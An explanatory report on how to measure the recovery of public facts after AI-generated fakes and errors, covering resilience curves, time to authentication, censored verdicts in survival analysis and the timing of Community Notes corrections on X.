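# Measuring how quickly a shared factual record recovers after AI-driven contamination

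## What it means for a factual record to be contaminated and to recover

The shared factual record consists of the public documents, media, reference works and AI answers that people treat as a common source of facts, together with what people believe from them. People use it when they look something up instead of finding it out themselves, such as whether a photograph shows a real event or what a medical trial found. Contamination is the entry of a false item or claim into the record. It is AI-driven when generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) made or spread the false item or claim. Recovery is the record's return towards its state before the contamination.

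False items entered the record long before generative AI, and people have always corrected some of them. AI has mainly made convincing ones easier to produce. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, treats the gradual erosion of "shared epistemic ground" as a greater danger than any individual fake. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults, 35% thought AI would make it harder to correct false information, and only 20% found it easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. The poll measures perceptions, so finding out whether correction has actually become slower or less complete requires a separate measurement, which must define what is recovering, from what, and to what level.

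### The four layers of the record

The record has four layers: media in circulation, written records, AI answers and public belief. An error can disappear from one layer and remain in another.

Media in circulation are the posts, pictures, recordings and news articles that pass through people's feeds. By August 2025 they included AI-generated photos and videos that appeared to show Donald Trump and the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with underage girls.

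Public belief needs its own layer because people can still believe a fake picture is real after every platform has removed it. For NewsGuard's *Reality Gap Index*, the polling firm YouGov asks 1,000 American adults whether three widespread false claims are true, and they answer "True", "False" or "Not Sure". In August 2025, 35% of Americans believed the Trump–Epstein images were authentic and another 38% were unsure, according to the NewsGuard summary in beSpacific's *Nearly Half of Americans in 2025 Believed False Claims Across Seven Months*. NewsGuard chooses the top claims afresh for each edition, so the index measures belief in current falsehoods at a single point and does not track whether belief in any one of them declines.

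Written records are the slower-moving documents: scientific papers, encyclopedias, court filings and government reports. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers against bibliographic databases to find cited works that do not exist. Some references failed to match even before chatbots came into use, because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases. The paper used that earlier failure rate as a baseline and counted only the excess, which came to an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 across four collections of papers. No layer of the record was ever free of error, so contamination in any layer has to mean error beyond the usual amount.

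AI answers are the responses people get from chatbots and AI search summaries. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens with an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. A growing minority of US adults use these tools. AP-NORC (2026) put daily chatbot use at 11%, up from 6% in 2024, and use of AI-powered search results at 15%, up from 7%. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, observes that people increasingly receive synthesised answers instead of finding and weighing sources themselves.

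The bee story also shows that errors can move between layers without anyone intending it. A human joke in the media layer became a confident statement in the answer layer. Zhao and colleagues warn that errors can spread from the scientific literature in the same way, since both people and AI systems draw on it. An analyst who watches only one layer may therefore record a recovery while copies of the error remain in other layers and can spread back.

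### Prevention, detection and recovery

Prevention keeps false items out of the record, and we can measure it by the share of false items that get past screening. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references get past moderation at arXiv, a large server for scientific preprints whose moderators do not aim to audit reference lists. They also traced 2,241 preprints from bioRxiv, a similar server for biology, to their published journal versions, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Neither figure measures how long an invented reference stays in print before somebody removes it, or how many readers rely on it in the meantime.

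Better prevention can make recovery look worse when it is judged only by the average time to correct a fake. Suppose a platform starts blocking the crude fakes that its users previously debunked within an hour. Fewer fakes get in, but the average correction time rises because the remaining fakes are more convincing.

A detector's accuracy is a separate measure, the share of test files that it correctly sorts into genuine and fake. Authentication in practice involves more than running a detector. A member of the Associated Press's fact-checking team, quoted in Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*, describes it as a mix of standard verification tools, reverse image search and consultation with experts, and adds that old giveaways such as extra fingers have disappeared. Even a perfect detector that took one second per file would shorten only the authentication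 step. Someone would still have to run it on the right file, publish the result, reach the people who saw the fake, and convince them.

### From first appearance to restored belief

In the simplest case five events follow one another, and each measure covers a particular stretch between them.

| Event | Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The false item appears | none | The start of the clock |
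| A competent party establishes whether it is genuine | Time to authentication | From first appearance to that finding |
| A correction becomes visible to the public | Correction latency | From first appearance to the visible correction |
| People exposed to the claim see the correction | Correction reach | The share of exposed people who have seen it by a stated date |
| Belief returns close to its starting point | Residual belief | The false belief left after correction, compared with people who never met the claim |

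Two of these are waiting times, and the other two are quantities measured at a chosen date. The waiting times overlap because both start when the item first appears. Suppose a forged recording appears at 9 a.m. on Monday, a laboratory identifies it as forged at 3 p.m., and a newspaper prints the finding at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The time to authentication is 6 hours and the correction latency is 24 hours. The 18-hour difference is a publishing delay, which better forensics would not shorten.

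Real cases do not always follow this order. Users of a platform may post a correction before any expert has examined the file. Authentication may show that the item was genuine, so there is nothing to correct. Some items still have no verdict when the observation ends, so only a minimum waiting time is known (statisticians call this right-censoring).

The measured recovery time also depends on the chosen start date. A fake may go unnoticed for three weeks before a popular account shares it. If recovery time is measured from the upload, even an immediate response to the surge in attention appears three weeks late. Both the upload date and the date of the surge are worth recording.

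Ferrara, whose paper proposes five measures, uses "correction latency" more broadly, for the time a community takes to agree on whether something is authentic, including how far the rebuttals reach. Measuring the stages of correction separately shows where it fails. In the personalised persuasion Ferrara describes, for example, different groups receive different false claims, so a correction may appear promptly but never reach the people most affected. A combined figure would hide the difference between the short latency and the poor reach.

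Researchers need to time the recovery of written records and AI answers separately from that of people's beliefs. An encyclopedia entry or a chatbot can keep repeating an error long after the public correction, whatever people believe by then.

### The recovery curve

A resilience curve can show these events together. Bruneau and colleagues introduced it in 2003, and engineers use it to study how power grids, hospitals and water systems come through disasters. It plots a system's performance over time, starting at a normal level, dropping when the disruption hits, and then climbing back. The equivalent for the factual record is a recovery curve, which shows how far the record, or belief in a false claim, still is from its level before contamination.

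Poulin and Kane (2021), in *Infrastructure Resilience Curves*, reviewed 273 publications that use such curves and set out the common ways to summarise them. Write P(t) for performance at time t and R(t) for the normal or reference level. The depth of the drop is the largest gap between them. The recovery time runs from the initial disruption to the completion of recovery. Total loss is the area between the two lines over an observation window from t₀ to t₁:

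Total loss = ∫ [R(t) − P(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

Engineers also measure the slope of the curve, which is how fast performance falls or recovers. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a paper on disruptions to metro services, lists magnitude, duration, integral and rate as the four main families of measure.

A hypothetical example shows why recovery time alone is not enough. Suppose that 90% of adults normally answer a factual question correctly. In each of two incidents, a fake immediately cuts that share to 50%, and the share returns to 90% after exactly ten days.

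In incident A, an early correction raises the share steadily to 86% by the end of the first day, and the last four points return evenly over the next nine days. The gap averages 22 points on the first day and 2 points over the other nine, so the loss is 22 + 9 × 2 = 40 percentage-point-days. In incident B, the share stays at 50% for nine days and then climbs steadily to 90% during the tenth, so the loss is 9 × 40 + 20 = 380 percentage-point-days.

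| | Incident A | Incident B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the drop | 40 points | 40 points |
| Time to full recovery | 10 days | 10 days |
| Time to 95% of the normal level | 1.0 days | 9.9 days |
| Total loss | 40 point-days | 380 point-days |

In a population of one million adults, one case amounts to 400,000 person-days without the right answer and the other to 3.8 million. The loss differs by a factor of 9.5 even though depth and recovery time are identical.

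The third row of the table shows that recovery time depends heavily on the definition of "recovered". Poulin and Kane note that recovery time is undefined if a system never fully recovers, and that some analysts avoid this by setting a threshold, such as 95% of normal ridership on a transit system. Here 95% of the normal level is 85.5%. Incident A passes that threshold after about a day and incident B only on the tenth, so their recovery times, which are equal without the threshold, now differ tenfold.

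Area measures have their own weakness, which is that the result depends on the length of the window. Over the ten days, the average share of adults with the right answer is 86% in incident A and 52% in incident B. Over 100 days, the averages are 89.6% and 86.2%, and incident B begins to look harmless. An unweighted area also counts all days equally, even though a day of false belief does more harm before a vote than after it. Ferrara describes AI-generated robocalls around the New Hampshire primary that imitated a well-known politician's voice and were meant to keep people from voting.

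Measuring recovery also requires choosing a reference level. A poll from before the incident gives a fixed reference, while a comparison group that never saw the claim gives one that moves as opinions drift for other reasons. Residual belief is measured using the second kind of reference, which is generally safer when weeks or months pass between measurements.

Finally, one curve describes only one incident. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) makes this point for infrastructure and adds that it takes many curves to learn about a system's general capacity to cope. Averaging them into one curve can mislead. The average of incidents A and B is 68% after the first day, a level that neither incident had then. It is better to report the spread of the individual losses and recovery times.

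### Where the concept comes under strain

The curve presupposes a starting level, a known truth and an eventual return. Each of these can be missing.

Breaking news often has no agreed starting point from which to measure recovery. After the shooting at the White House Correspondents' Dinner in April 2026, a NewsGuard/YouGov poll reported by Ground News found that 45% of American adults said the shooting was real and 32% were unsure. Most of the rest thought it was staged. Generative AI may have played no part in these beliefs. They had no earlier level to return to, because nobody had beliefs about the shooting before it happened.

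Even a new claim can have a clear starting point. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* describes "bixonimania", an invented skin condition that several popular chatbots presented as real. The disease did not exist, so recovery is complete when no chatbot says that it does. When a real event is new, the record has to form before it can be restored. *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media* (2026) offers one way to observe this stage, by tracking imbalances between the public's demand for information and the supply of it; the start of the COVID-19 vaccine debate and the later vaccination campaigns coincided with pronounced peaks. In such a case an analyst can measure how long people take to converge on the established account, or compare those who met the false version with those who did not, but neither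 measures a return to an earlier record.

Recovery is harder to measure when the truth of a claim is still in dispute. Shao defines misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence, so what counts as misinformation can change as the evidence does. If the evidence is later overturned, what looked like recovery was the spread of an error, and the recovery curve has to be redrawn. It helps to assess an item separately from the claim it supports. A forged memo about a bribe is a forgery whether or not anyone took a bribe, so time to authentication is a sensible measure for the memo even while the accusation is unresolved. For the accusation itself, one can assess only whether the record represents the dispute fairly. AI answers may do badly on this measure because, as Shao notes, AI tools often give answers where the science is unsettled or no credible ground truth exists.

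In the remaining case, the record settles at a new, worse level. If the share of right answers in a third incident falls from 90% to 50% and then levels off at 80%, it has regained 30 of the 40 lost points, or 75%. It has no recovery time, even under the 95% threshold, because 80% is below the required 85.5%. Total loss grows by 10 point-days every day for as long as measurement continues. An honest report would give the fraction regained, the level at which the curve flattened and the date of the last observation.

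Lowering the reference level can hide lasting losses. Poulin and Kane describe utility studies that leave permanently lost customers out of the target, and the difference can be large: three years after Hurricane Katrina, some regions had half as many electricity customers as before. A utility that has reconnected everyone who still lives in such a region has done its job, but the region has not recovered. Similarly, people who have given up on a news source no longer count among its misinformed readers, so dropping them from the baseline would make a loss of trust look like success.

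It is uncertain whether factual records get stuck like this. In a simulation from *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026), a temporary surge of misinformation pushes the system into a state of lower trust and lower credibility, where it tends to stay. This shows a possible mechanism, but the model was designed with costs that depend on trust. A record can also stay below its old level even if no single incident damages it permanently. *Resilience* (2026) points out that when recovery is slow enough, the next shock arrives before the system is back to normal.

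Invented references in science look more like this steady inflow than like one shock followed by a repair. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a Lancet study by Topaz and colleagues, which found that about one biomedical paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. The rate was still rising at the last measurement, so there was not yet a recovery to measure.

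## Time to authentication: how long it takes to establish what is real

Any measurement of time to authentication depends on two decisions: when the clock starts, and whose verdict stops it.

### When the clock starts

Time to authentication can vary widely depending on which event starts the count, as a fake video of the philanthropist Susan Dell dancing at a party shows. According to *FAKE Video of Susan Dell Dancing Was AI-Generated* (2026), by the US fact-checking website Lead Stories, an Instagram account posted the clip on 16 October 2026 with an AI disclaimer and a caption naming the video generator. A second account reposted it on 23 October and also disclosed the use of AI. On 28 October an account on X shared it with the comment "this isn't AI", and Lead Stories published its fact-check the next day. The time to authentication is thirteen days from the first upload and one day from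 the false claim.

The one-day figure is the most useful for a study of contamination, because a video openly labelled as AI puts nothing false into the record until somebody presents it as real. Zero days would also be defensible, since the maker disclosed the video's origin in the original Instagram post, but the copy on X lacked that disclosure. For an unlabelled fake, the clock should start at the upload, because the upload itself is the contamination. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) applies the same logic to citations, starting the clock only when a paper is both cited on Wikipedia and officially retracted, since before then there is nothing to correct.

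Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Giant Sea Worm Emerging Behind Cruise Ship Is AI-Generated* (2026) was published on 23 November, twenty days after the post it examined. The examination seems to have taken a morning, as the file names of the article's screenshots carry times between 9:25 and 10:29 a.m. on the day of publication. Time to authentication therefore includes both the wait before anyone competent looks at an item and the examination itself. A faster detector would have shortened only the examination, saving minutes out of the twenty days in this case.

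### Whose verdict stops it

Somebody usually objects to a false post within minutes. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, collected 2.2 million comments on 1,841 misleading posts and used a language model to find those that corrected the post with reasoning or evidence. The first such comment appeared after a median of 0.1 hours, or about six minutes. Users took a median of 9.7 hours to write a Community Note, X's own form of correction, and other users still had to approve the note before the public saw it.

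A comment posted after six minutes may well be right, but its readers can't yet know that. All the posts in the sample were misleading, so the timings do not show how often commenters are just as quick to accuse a genuine post. A chatbot's quick answer doesn't establish what is real either. In the sea-worm post, a user playfully asked Grok, X's chatbot, what was coming out of the ocean, and Grok replied the same day that it was "a colossal deep-sea worm".

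A workable rule is to measure until someone produces evidence tied to the particular item. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a test set of 600 AI images and 638 real photographs, uses a rule like this for its labels. Human reviewers accept a label only if a disclosure, an original photograph, a generation mark or an investigation establishes the image's origin. The exact time of the verdict is often missing, because fact-checkers record when they published an article rather than when they became sure. Most published figures therefore include some publishing delay and are upper limits on the time to authentication.

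As with the forged memo about a bribe, authenticating an item does not establish whether the claim attached to it is true. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. Showing that the photograph is real does not establish whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile, and the reporters had to consult experts to find that out. A false claim may also still need refuting when readers can tell at once that an image is AI-generated. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes an image of a bridge collapse in Chongqing that carried an explicit AI label and still accompanied a harmful false report of an emergency.

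### How investigators reach a verdict

The best breakdown of methods comes from Full Fact. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 of the charity's articles from January 2025 to March 2026 in which AI had or may have had a role, and recorded the evidence each one used. Most used several kinds.

| Evidence | Articles (of 112) | Example or detail |
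|---|---|---|
| Visual or audio glitches | 68 | A soldier with three hands |
| Conflict with verified facts | 63 | Nicolás Maduro in different clothes from those in verified photographs |
| No corroboration | 60 | No reports of a satellite that Iran had supposedly shot down |
| Resemblance to earlier fakes | 47 | The same backgrounds and style of voiceover |
| Watermarks and written disclaimers | 36 | Google marks in 18 articles, 13 of them invisible to the eye |
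| Statement from the subject or another interested party | 32 | A retailer's denial |
| Expert analysis | 19 | Academic specialists in image forensics |
| Track record of the account | 18 | An account that declares itself satirical |
| Admission by the account | 11 | A statement that it used AI |

Much of this work is ordinary investigation. Source tracing means following an item back to its first upload or to the real footage behind it. In the Dell case, two account names visible in the video led to the Instagram posts and their disclaimers, which settled the matter. For altered videos of politicians, checkers can often find the authentic recording and compare it with the altered one. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues note that audio is harder, partly because a skilled human impersonator can produce the same result as a voice generator.

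Glitches rank first in the table, but they are becoming less common, and people are poor at judging what is real without them. In Pavão (2025), *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people sorted pictures into real and AI-generated and were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The images were deliberately difficult and people spent only about seven seconds on each, so the result applies more to scrolling through a feed than to careful investigation.

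Forensic detectors, which estimate how likely it is that AI made a file, are quick, but their scores often need interpretation. One detector scored the Dell clip at 87.5%, while another's score rose from 4% to 99% as the video went on. The same two tools scored the sea worm at 99.9% and 78%. Lead Stories also searched for news reports of such a creature and found none. Journalists at the workshop behind *Holding the Line* said a 70% confidence rating was of little use to them, because they need to tell readers whether an image is genuine and often cannot explain where the number came from.

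When ordinary methods fail, journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups can send suspicious files to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a panel of forensic specialists that the human rights organisation WITNESS has run since March 2023. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* reports that detection tools failed or gave unreliable results in 36% of the cases analysed. In 33% of cases the experts also used other methods, such as metadata analysis or tracking related accounts. Audio recordings made up 64% of the cases, videos 31% and images 5%. The sample is small, at just over 40 cases according to WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, so the tools failed or were unreliable in only about fifteen. It also probably leans towards hard cases, since journalists have less reason to send in files they can check themselves.

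Whether a file can be authenticated depends partly on its quality and on how closely it resembles the detectors' training data. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) describes an easy case, a deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president, who faces the camera and speaks clearly with no background noise. Public detectors gave conflicting results on an image of Mexico's president with the drug lord El Chapo, and one labelled the original photograph as manipulated, but the Force's better tools established that the image was fake. A video that supposedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine was too poor in quality for any detector. The tools also failed on a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan's civil war, because radio speech sounds unlike the audio used to train them.

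WITNESS turned this experience into TRIED (Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection), a checklist for judging detection tools. It covers performance on real-world files, clarity of results, accessibility, fairness across languages and populations, regular updating, and fit with the rest of an investigation. The report also proposes measuring how long a tool takes to give a result and comparing human-assisted work with automated work. These measurements would show how much of the examination time a tool saves.

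### Provenance signals

A provenance signal is signed metadata or a watermark that shows where a file came from. It speeds up authentication because a checker can read the origin from the file instead of inferring it. Under the main metadata standard, set by an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), cameras or software attach a cryptographically signed record of how a file was made and edited. Google's SynthID instead hides a watermark in the image or sound itself.

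OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that the company's images would carry both, and introduced a public checking tool. OpenAI extended the watermark and the tool to audio in July. The tool now accepts images, audio files and PDFs, but OpenAI designed it to find only signals from its own products, so it can find no signal in an image from another company's generator.

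Metadata can disappear when somebody uploads, converts or screenshots a file. A watermark survives more of these changes but carries less information. Even organisations that want to keep the metadata can lose it. Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organisation whose photo-import software deleted the C2PA record until the vendor fixed it. The newsroom's publishing system still removes the record before readers see the picture.

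A missing signal therefore has at least three possible explanations: the file is genuine, it came from a generator that adds no readable signal, or the signal was lost as the file was shared. So OpenAI's tool gives no definite result when it finds no signal.

Finding no watermark or disclaimer on a suspicious item is only weak evidence that it is genuine. In Full Fact's set, 76 of the 112 articles (68%) reported no watermark or written disclaimer. For a rough calculation, suppose that half of all suspicious items are fake, that 68% of the fakes carry no readable mark, and that genuine items never carry one. Out of 200 suspicious items, 68 fakes and 100 genuine items would then have no readable mark. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that an item is fake from 50% to 68/168, or about 40%, which is far too small a change to count the item as authenticated.

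Finding an AI signal in a file is much stronger evidence than finding none, but it doesn't prove that the pictured event is fake. A photographer may have used an AI tool to clean up the background of a real picture.

### Measured turnaround times and missing verdicts

Few organisations publish how long authentication takes. WITNESS promises "timely" analysis in *Our Work on AI* but gives no figure. Some of the best measurements are older and concern rumours in general. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, dated the earliest post about each of 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated rumours from the 2022 US midterm elections and searched Google for fact-checks. The median first fact-check appeared four days after the rumour, and 32% took more than a week.

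But those figures cover only the 63 rumours that received a fact-check. Leaving out the other 72 makes the system look faster than it was, although it is unclear what waiting time to assign them.

In statistical terms, those 72 rumours are right-censored. Each item has a true waiting time T and a time C at which observation ends, and the analyst sees only the smaller of the two, as *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) sets out. A minimum waiting time is still real information, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which comes from medical research, makes use of it. The formula for the share of items still without a verdict at time t is:

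S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), over all verdict times tᵢ up to t

Here nᵢ is the number of items still open and under observation just before time tᵢ, and dᵢ is the number that receive a verdict at that time. Each factor is the share of open items that stay open at tᵢ, and their product is the share that has stayed open throughout.

Suppose an analyst follows ten suspicious items for 72 hours. Six receive a verdict, after 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20 hours, and four are still open at the end.

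| Hours since appearance | Open just before | Verdicts | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 40% |

The median is 6.5 hours for the six resolved items. For all ten items it is 12 hours, the point at which the share still open falls to 50%. A study that collects finished fact-checks and works backwards would get the 6.5-hour figure.

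In this example, simple counting would give the same shares because the analyst watched every open item for the full 72 hours. The formula is needed when items appear at different times. Suppose one of the four open items had appeared only 6 hours before the study ended. It would count as open at 2, 3 and 5 hours and then leave the calculation. The estimated share still open after 12 hours would be 47%, compared with 44% if the item were excluded entirely and 50% if it were assumed to stay open.

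The same reasoning rules out the four-day median for the midterm rumours. Only 47% of the 135 rumours had received a fact-check by the time the researchers searched, so the share without one never fell to the 50% needed to calculate a median time.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that the reason an item drops out of observation is unrelated to how long it would have taken to authenticate. *Effect of right censoring bias on survival analysis* (2020) says no statistical test can prove or exclude this assumption, and it often fails for authentication. Full Fact, like other fact-checkers, does not pursue some inconclusive investigations beyond the initial research. If a study loses track of hard items in this way, authentication will look quicker than it is. The safest design registers every suspicious item when it is first noticed and follows all of them to a fixed date.

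### Popular threads and the first request for evidence

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, apply these ideas to an earlier moment, when someone in a discussion first asks for or offers evidence. They collected threads from January and early February 2026 in two Reddit communities about AI agents, the mostly speculative r/moltbook and the more practical r/openclaw. They counted a comment as a verification cue if it contained a web link or matched a list of expressions such as "source", "proof" or "I checked".

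In r/moltbook, popular threads seemed to get their first cue much later. Among threads that got a cue, the median wait was 4.2 hours for popular threads and 0.3 hours for the others. Only 27% of the popular threads got one within an hour, compared with 72% of the others. The paper suggests that people take a post's popularity as a sign that somebody has already checked it.

These percentages leave out most of the threads. A cue appeared in 37 of 112 popular threads and in 54 of 336 others. Multiplying out, about 10 popular threads had a cue within an hour, which is 9% of all popular threads, and about 39 of the others did, which is 12%. The large gap has nearly gone. After 24 hours the order reverses, with about 27% of popular threads and 15% of the others having a cue. (These are simple shares, which ignore that some threads appeared shortly before the data ended.)

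A likely reason is that popular threads attract comments for longer, so they have more chances to receive a late cue. A thread that stops after two comments can only have an early cue or none. The paper plots threads without a cue as right-censored but excludes them from its headline percentages and medians. The data are therefore weak evidence that popularity delays checking. They fit at least as well with popular threads receiving more checking overall, some of it late.

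The keyword method also misses sarcasm and technical objections that use none of the listed words, and it can count a link posted for another reason. In r/openclaw the median wait was 0.00 hours, which after rounding means under 18 seconds. Hardly anyone reads a post and asks for a source that fast, so automatic comments containing links may have triggered some of the matches. Posts counted as "popular" with a score of only 6 in r/moltbook and 3 in r/openclaw. A correctly identified request for evidence is still only the start of authentication, because nobody may ever answer it.

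### Proving that a genuine item is genuine

An investigator can expose a fake with one decisive finding, such as a third hand or a match with the original footage, but has no equivalent way to prove that an item is genuine. The investigator has to rule out generation, editing and impersonation, and finding no trace of one is little evidence against the others. When a Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake, WITNESS's experts concluded that it was authentic but struggled to produce evidence for that.

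*Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes how much work authentication can take. For a leaked call attributed to a Georgian clergyman, fact-checkers needed to know whether AI had made the recording and whether he was the speaker. For a recording of a Bolivian businessman, one team generated an AI version of his voice and compared it with the file. A linguist's analysis of speech rhythm and grammar helped confirm a recording of former president Evo Morales. Methods like these need samples of the person's real speech, and few may be publicly available for less well-known people.

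Genuine items may therefore take longer to authenticate than fakes take to expose, and a study should report the two times separately. Fact-checkers' archives are a poor source for this comparison. As Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues explain, investigations that uncover no misinformation may stop at the initial research, so the archives lean heavily towards fakes. Signed records from cameras could make new photographs quicker to authenticate, if the records reached the people checking them.

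### Verdicts that stay inconclusive

Some items never get a clear answer. The Force's detectors gave inconclusive results on a low-resolution video of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture. The experts received footage of an Israeli strike on a Tehran street as a recording of a screen playing security-camera video, and each copy had removed some of the traces that detectors use.

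The number of inconclusive items depends on the question and the certainty required. All 112 items in the Full Fact study were false or misleading in some way, but only 33 articles stated unequivocally that AI was involved, and another 13 said that it "almost certainly" was. This leaves 71% of the items unresolved if only an unequivocal finding of AI involvement counts, and 59% if "almost certainly" is enough. A study of AI-driven contamination needs a verdict on AI involvement as well as on accuracy, and the two may come at different times.

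An investigation that ends without an answer also differs from one that is still going on. If experts had given up on two of the four open items in the example above after 10 hours, treating those two as censored would assume that they would have been resolved at the same rate as the rest. The Kaplan–Meier estimate would then be that 70% of items were resolved by 20 hours, when the true figure is 60%. According to the 2020 paper on censoring, almost half of the Kaplan–Meier analyses in medical journals are open to this kind of error. The remedy is to count "closed without a verdict" as a separate outcome, and to report for each date how many items investigators have found genuine, found fake, given up on or not yet settled.

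Studies also need to track wrong verdicts, because these end the measurement before anyone has established what is real. In a Georgian court case, a detector flagged a video as AI-made because somebody had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle on it, and human experts had to correct the result. A study that recorded the detector's answer as the verdict would have counted the case as a quick, successful authentication.

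## Time until a correction is visible

Correction latency is the time until a correction is visible to the public. It usually includes the time taken to write, approve and publish the correction after authentication. These later steps can fail even when authentication is quick.

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026, posts on X alleged that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, the researcher Renée DiResta explains that the Associated Press's automated feed loaded one group of candidates sixty seconds before the group that included Pratt, and someone took a screenshot in between. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either main rival. County data quickly settled the question, and the governor's press office, a federal prosecutor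 and professional fact-checkers all publicly rejected the claim. But no correction appeared beneath the posts themselves, which had about 25 million views.

The claim thus had a short correction latency on fact-checking websites, but its latency on X could not be measured. Reports of latency therefore need to state where the correction became visible. Most of the detailed measurements come from X because it publishes its notes and ratings.

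### How a Community Note reaches the public

Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, describe the rules of Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections. Contributors need a verified phone number and six months on the platform, and they rate other people's notes until they earn the right to write their own. A note then goes through four steps:

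1. A contributor writes a short note explaining why a post is misleading, usually with a link to a source. (Contributors can also write notes arguing that a post is fine, but X never displays these.)
2. The note starts with the status "needs more ratings". Other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and it needs at least five ratings to go further.
3. An algorithm works out whether people who usually disagree both find the note helpful. If they do, X displays it beneath the post.
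4. The status can still change for two weeks after the note's creation. Then X locks it.

The algorithm in the third step infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, without asking about their politics. In its basic form, it predicts each rating like this:

Predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is the rater's general generosity, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is the note's slant. The remaining term, iₙ, is the approval that viewpoint does not explain, and X displays the note if iₙ is high enough. Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the inferred viewpoint closely matches the political left-right divide.

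Suppose 60 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning contributors rate two notes. Forty-five contributors on the left and 15 on the right rate the first note "helpful", which is 75% of each side. All 60 on the left and nobody on the right rate the second "helpful". Each note gets 60 "helpful" ratings out of 80, so a majority vote would treat them alike. The algorithm attributes much of the second note's support to its slant and scores it roughly as if half of a balanced crowd had rated it "helpful", so the first note is much more likely to appear.

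Two other features hold notes back. The algorithm pulls every iₙ towards zero, and only many ratings can overcome the pull, so a note with few ratings scores lower than an equally good one with many. The second feature is a filter for notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines. According to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study from a think tank that favours limited government, this filter can block a note that most of its raters liked.

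### Why the published delays differ

Published figures for the delay range from six hours to two weeks. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) wrote *The trust-consensus paradox* for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. They matched displayed notes to the English-language posts the notes corrected. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) analysed all 1.76 million notes that contributors had submitted by March 2025.

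| Source | Start | End | Median | Mean | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Post | Visible note | 15.6 hours | not given | English-language posts with a visible note, March 2024 to March 2025 |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Post | First helpful note | 15.3 hours | 65.7 hours | Posts with a note whose final status was "helpful", 2023 to May 2025 |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Note written | Helpful status | 6.2 hours | 21.7 hours | Notes whose final status was "helpful", 2023 to May 2025 |
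| R Street | Note written | First verdict, helpful or not | 6.0 hours (AI), 6.3 hours (human) | 21 to 22 hours | Notes with a verdict, September 2025 to March 2026 |
| DDIA | Note submitted | Published "in a definite way" | not given | 14 days | Published notes, early 2025 |

The same delay has a mean of 65.7 hours and medians of about 15 hours because a few corrections take much longer than the rest. More than half of the eventual corrections appear within a day. For example, if corrections appear on five posts after 5, 10, 15, 30 and 270 hours, the median is 15 hours and the mean is 66.

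The six-hour figures are shorter because they are measured from when a contributor writes the note. Average delays, unlike medians, add up across stages, so subtracting the 21.7-hour average from the 65.7-hour average leaves about 44 hours, or two thirds of the average delay, before anyone writes the note that X eventually displays. This result is approximate because the 65.7-hour figure counts only the first helpful note on each post. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that notes written longer after the post took longer to be approved and were approved less often.

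The 14-day average probably measures the time until X locks a note's status, not the time until the note is first displayed. X locks the status two weeks after the note is created, so if the average measured first display, nearly every published note would have won approval at the last possible moment. The date of the lock also fits DDIA's phrase "in a definite way" much better, and it would explain why DDIA found an average of more than 100 days for 2022. X announced the lock in January 2023 and applied it to older notes too, and by then many notes from 2022 were months old.

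These figures all exclude notes that never got a decision. R Street's medians cover 57,639 of 423,915 notes, or about 14%. Because most notes never get a decision, the full set has no median waiting time, as with the midterm rumours.

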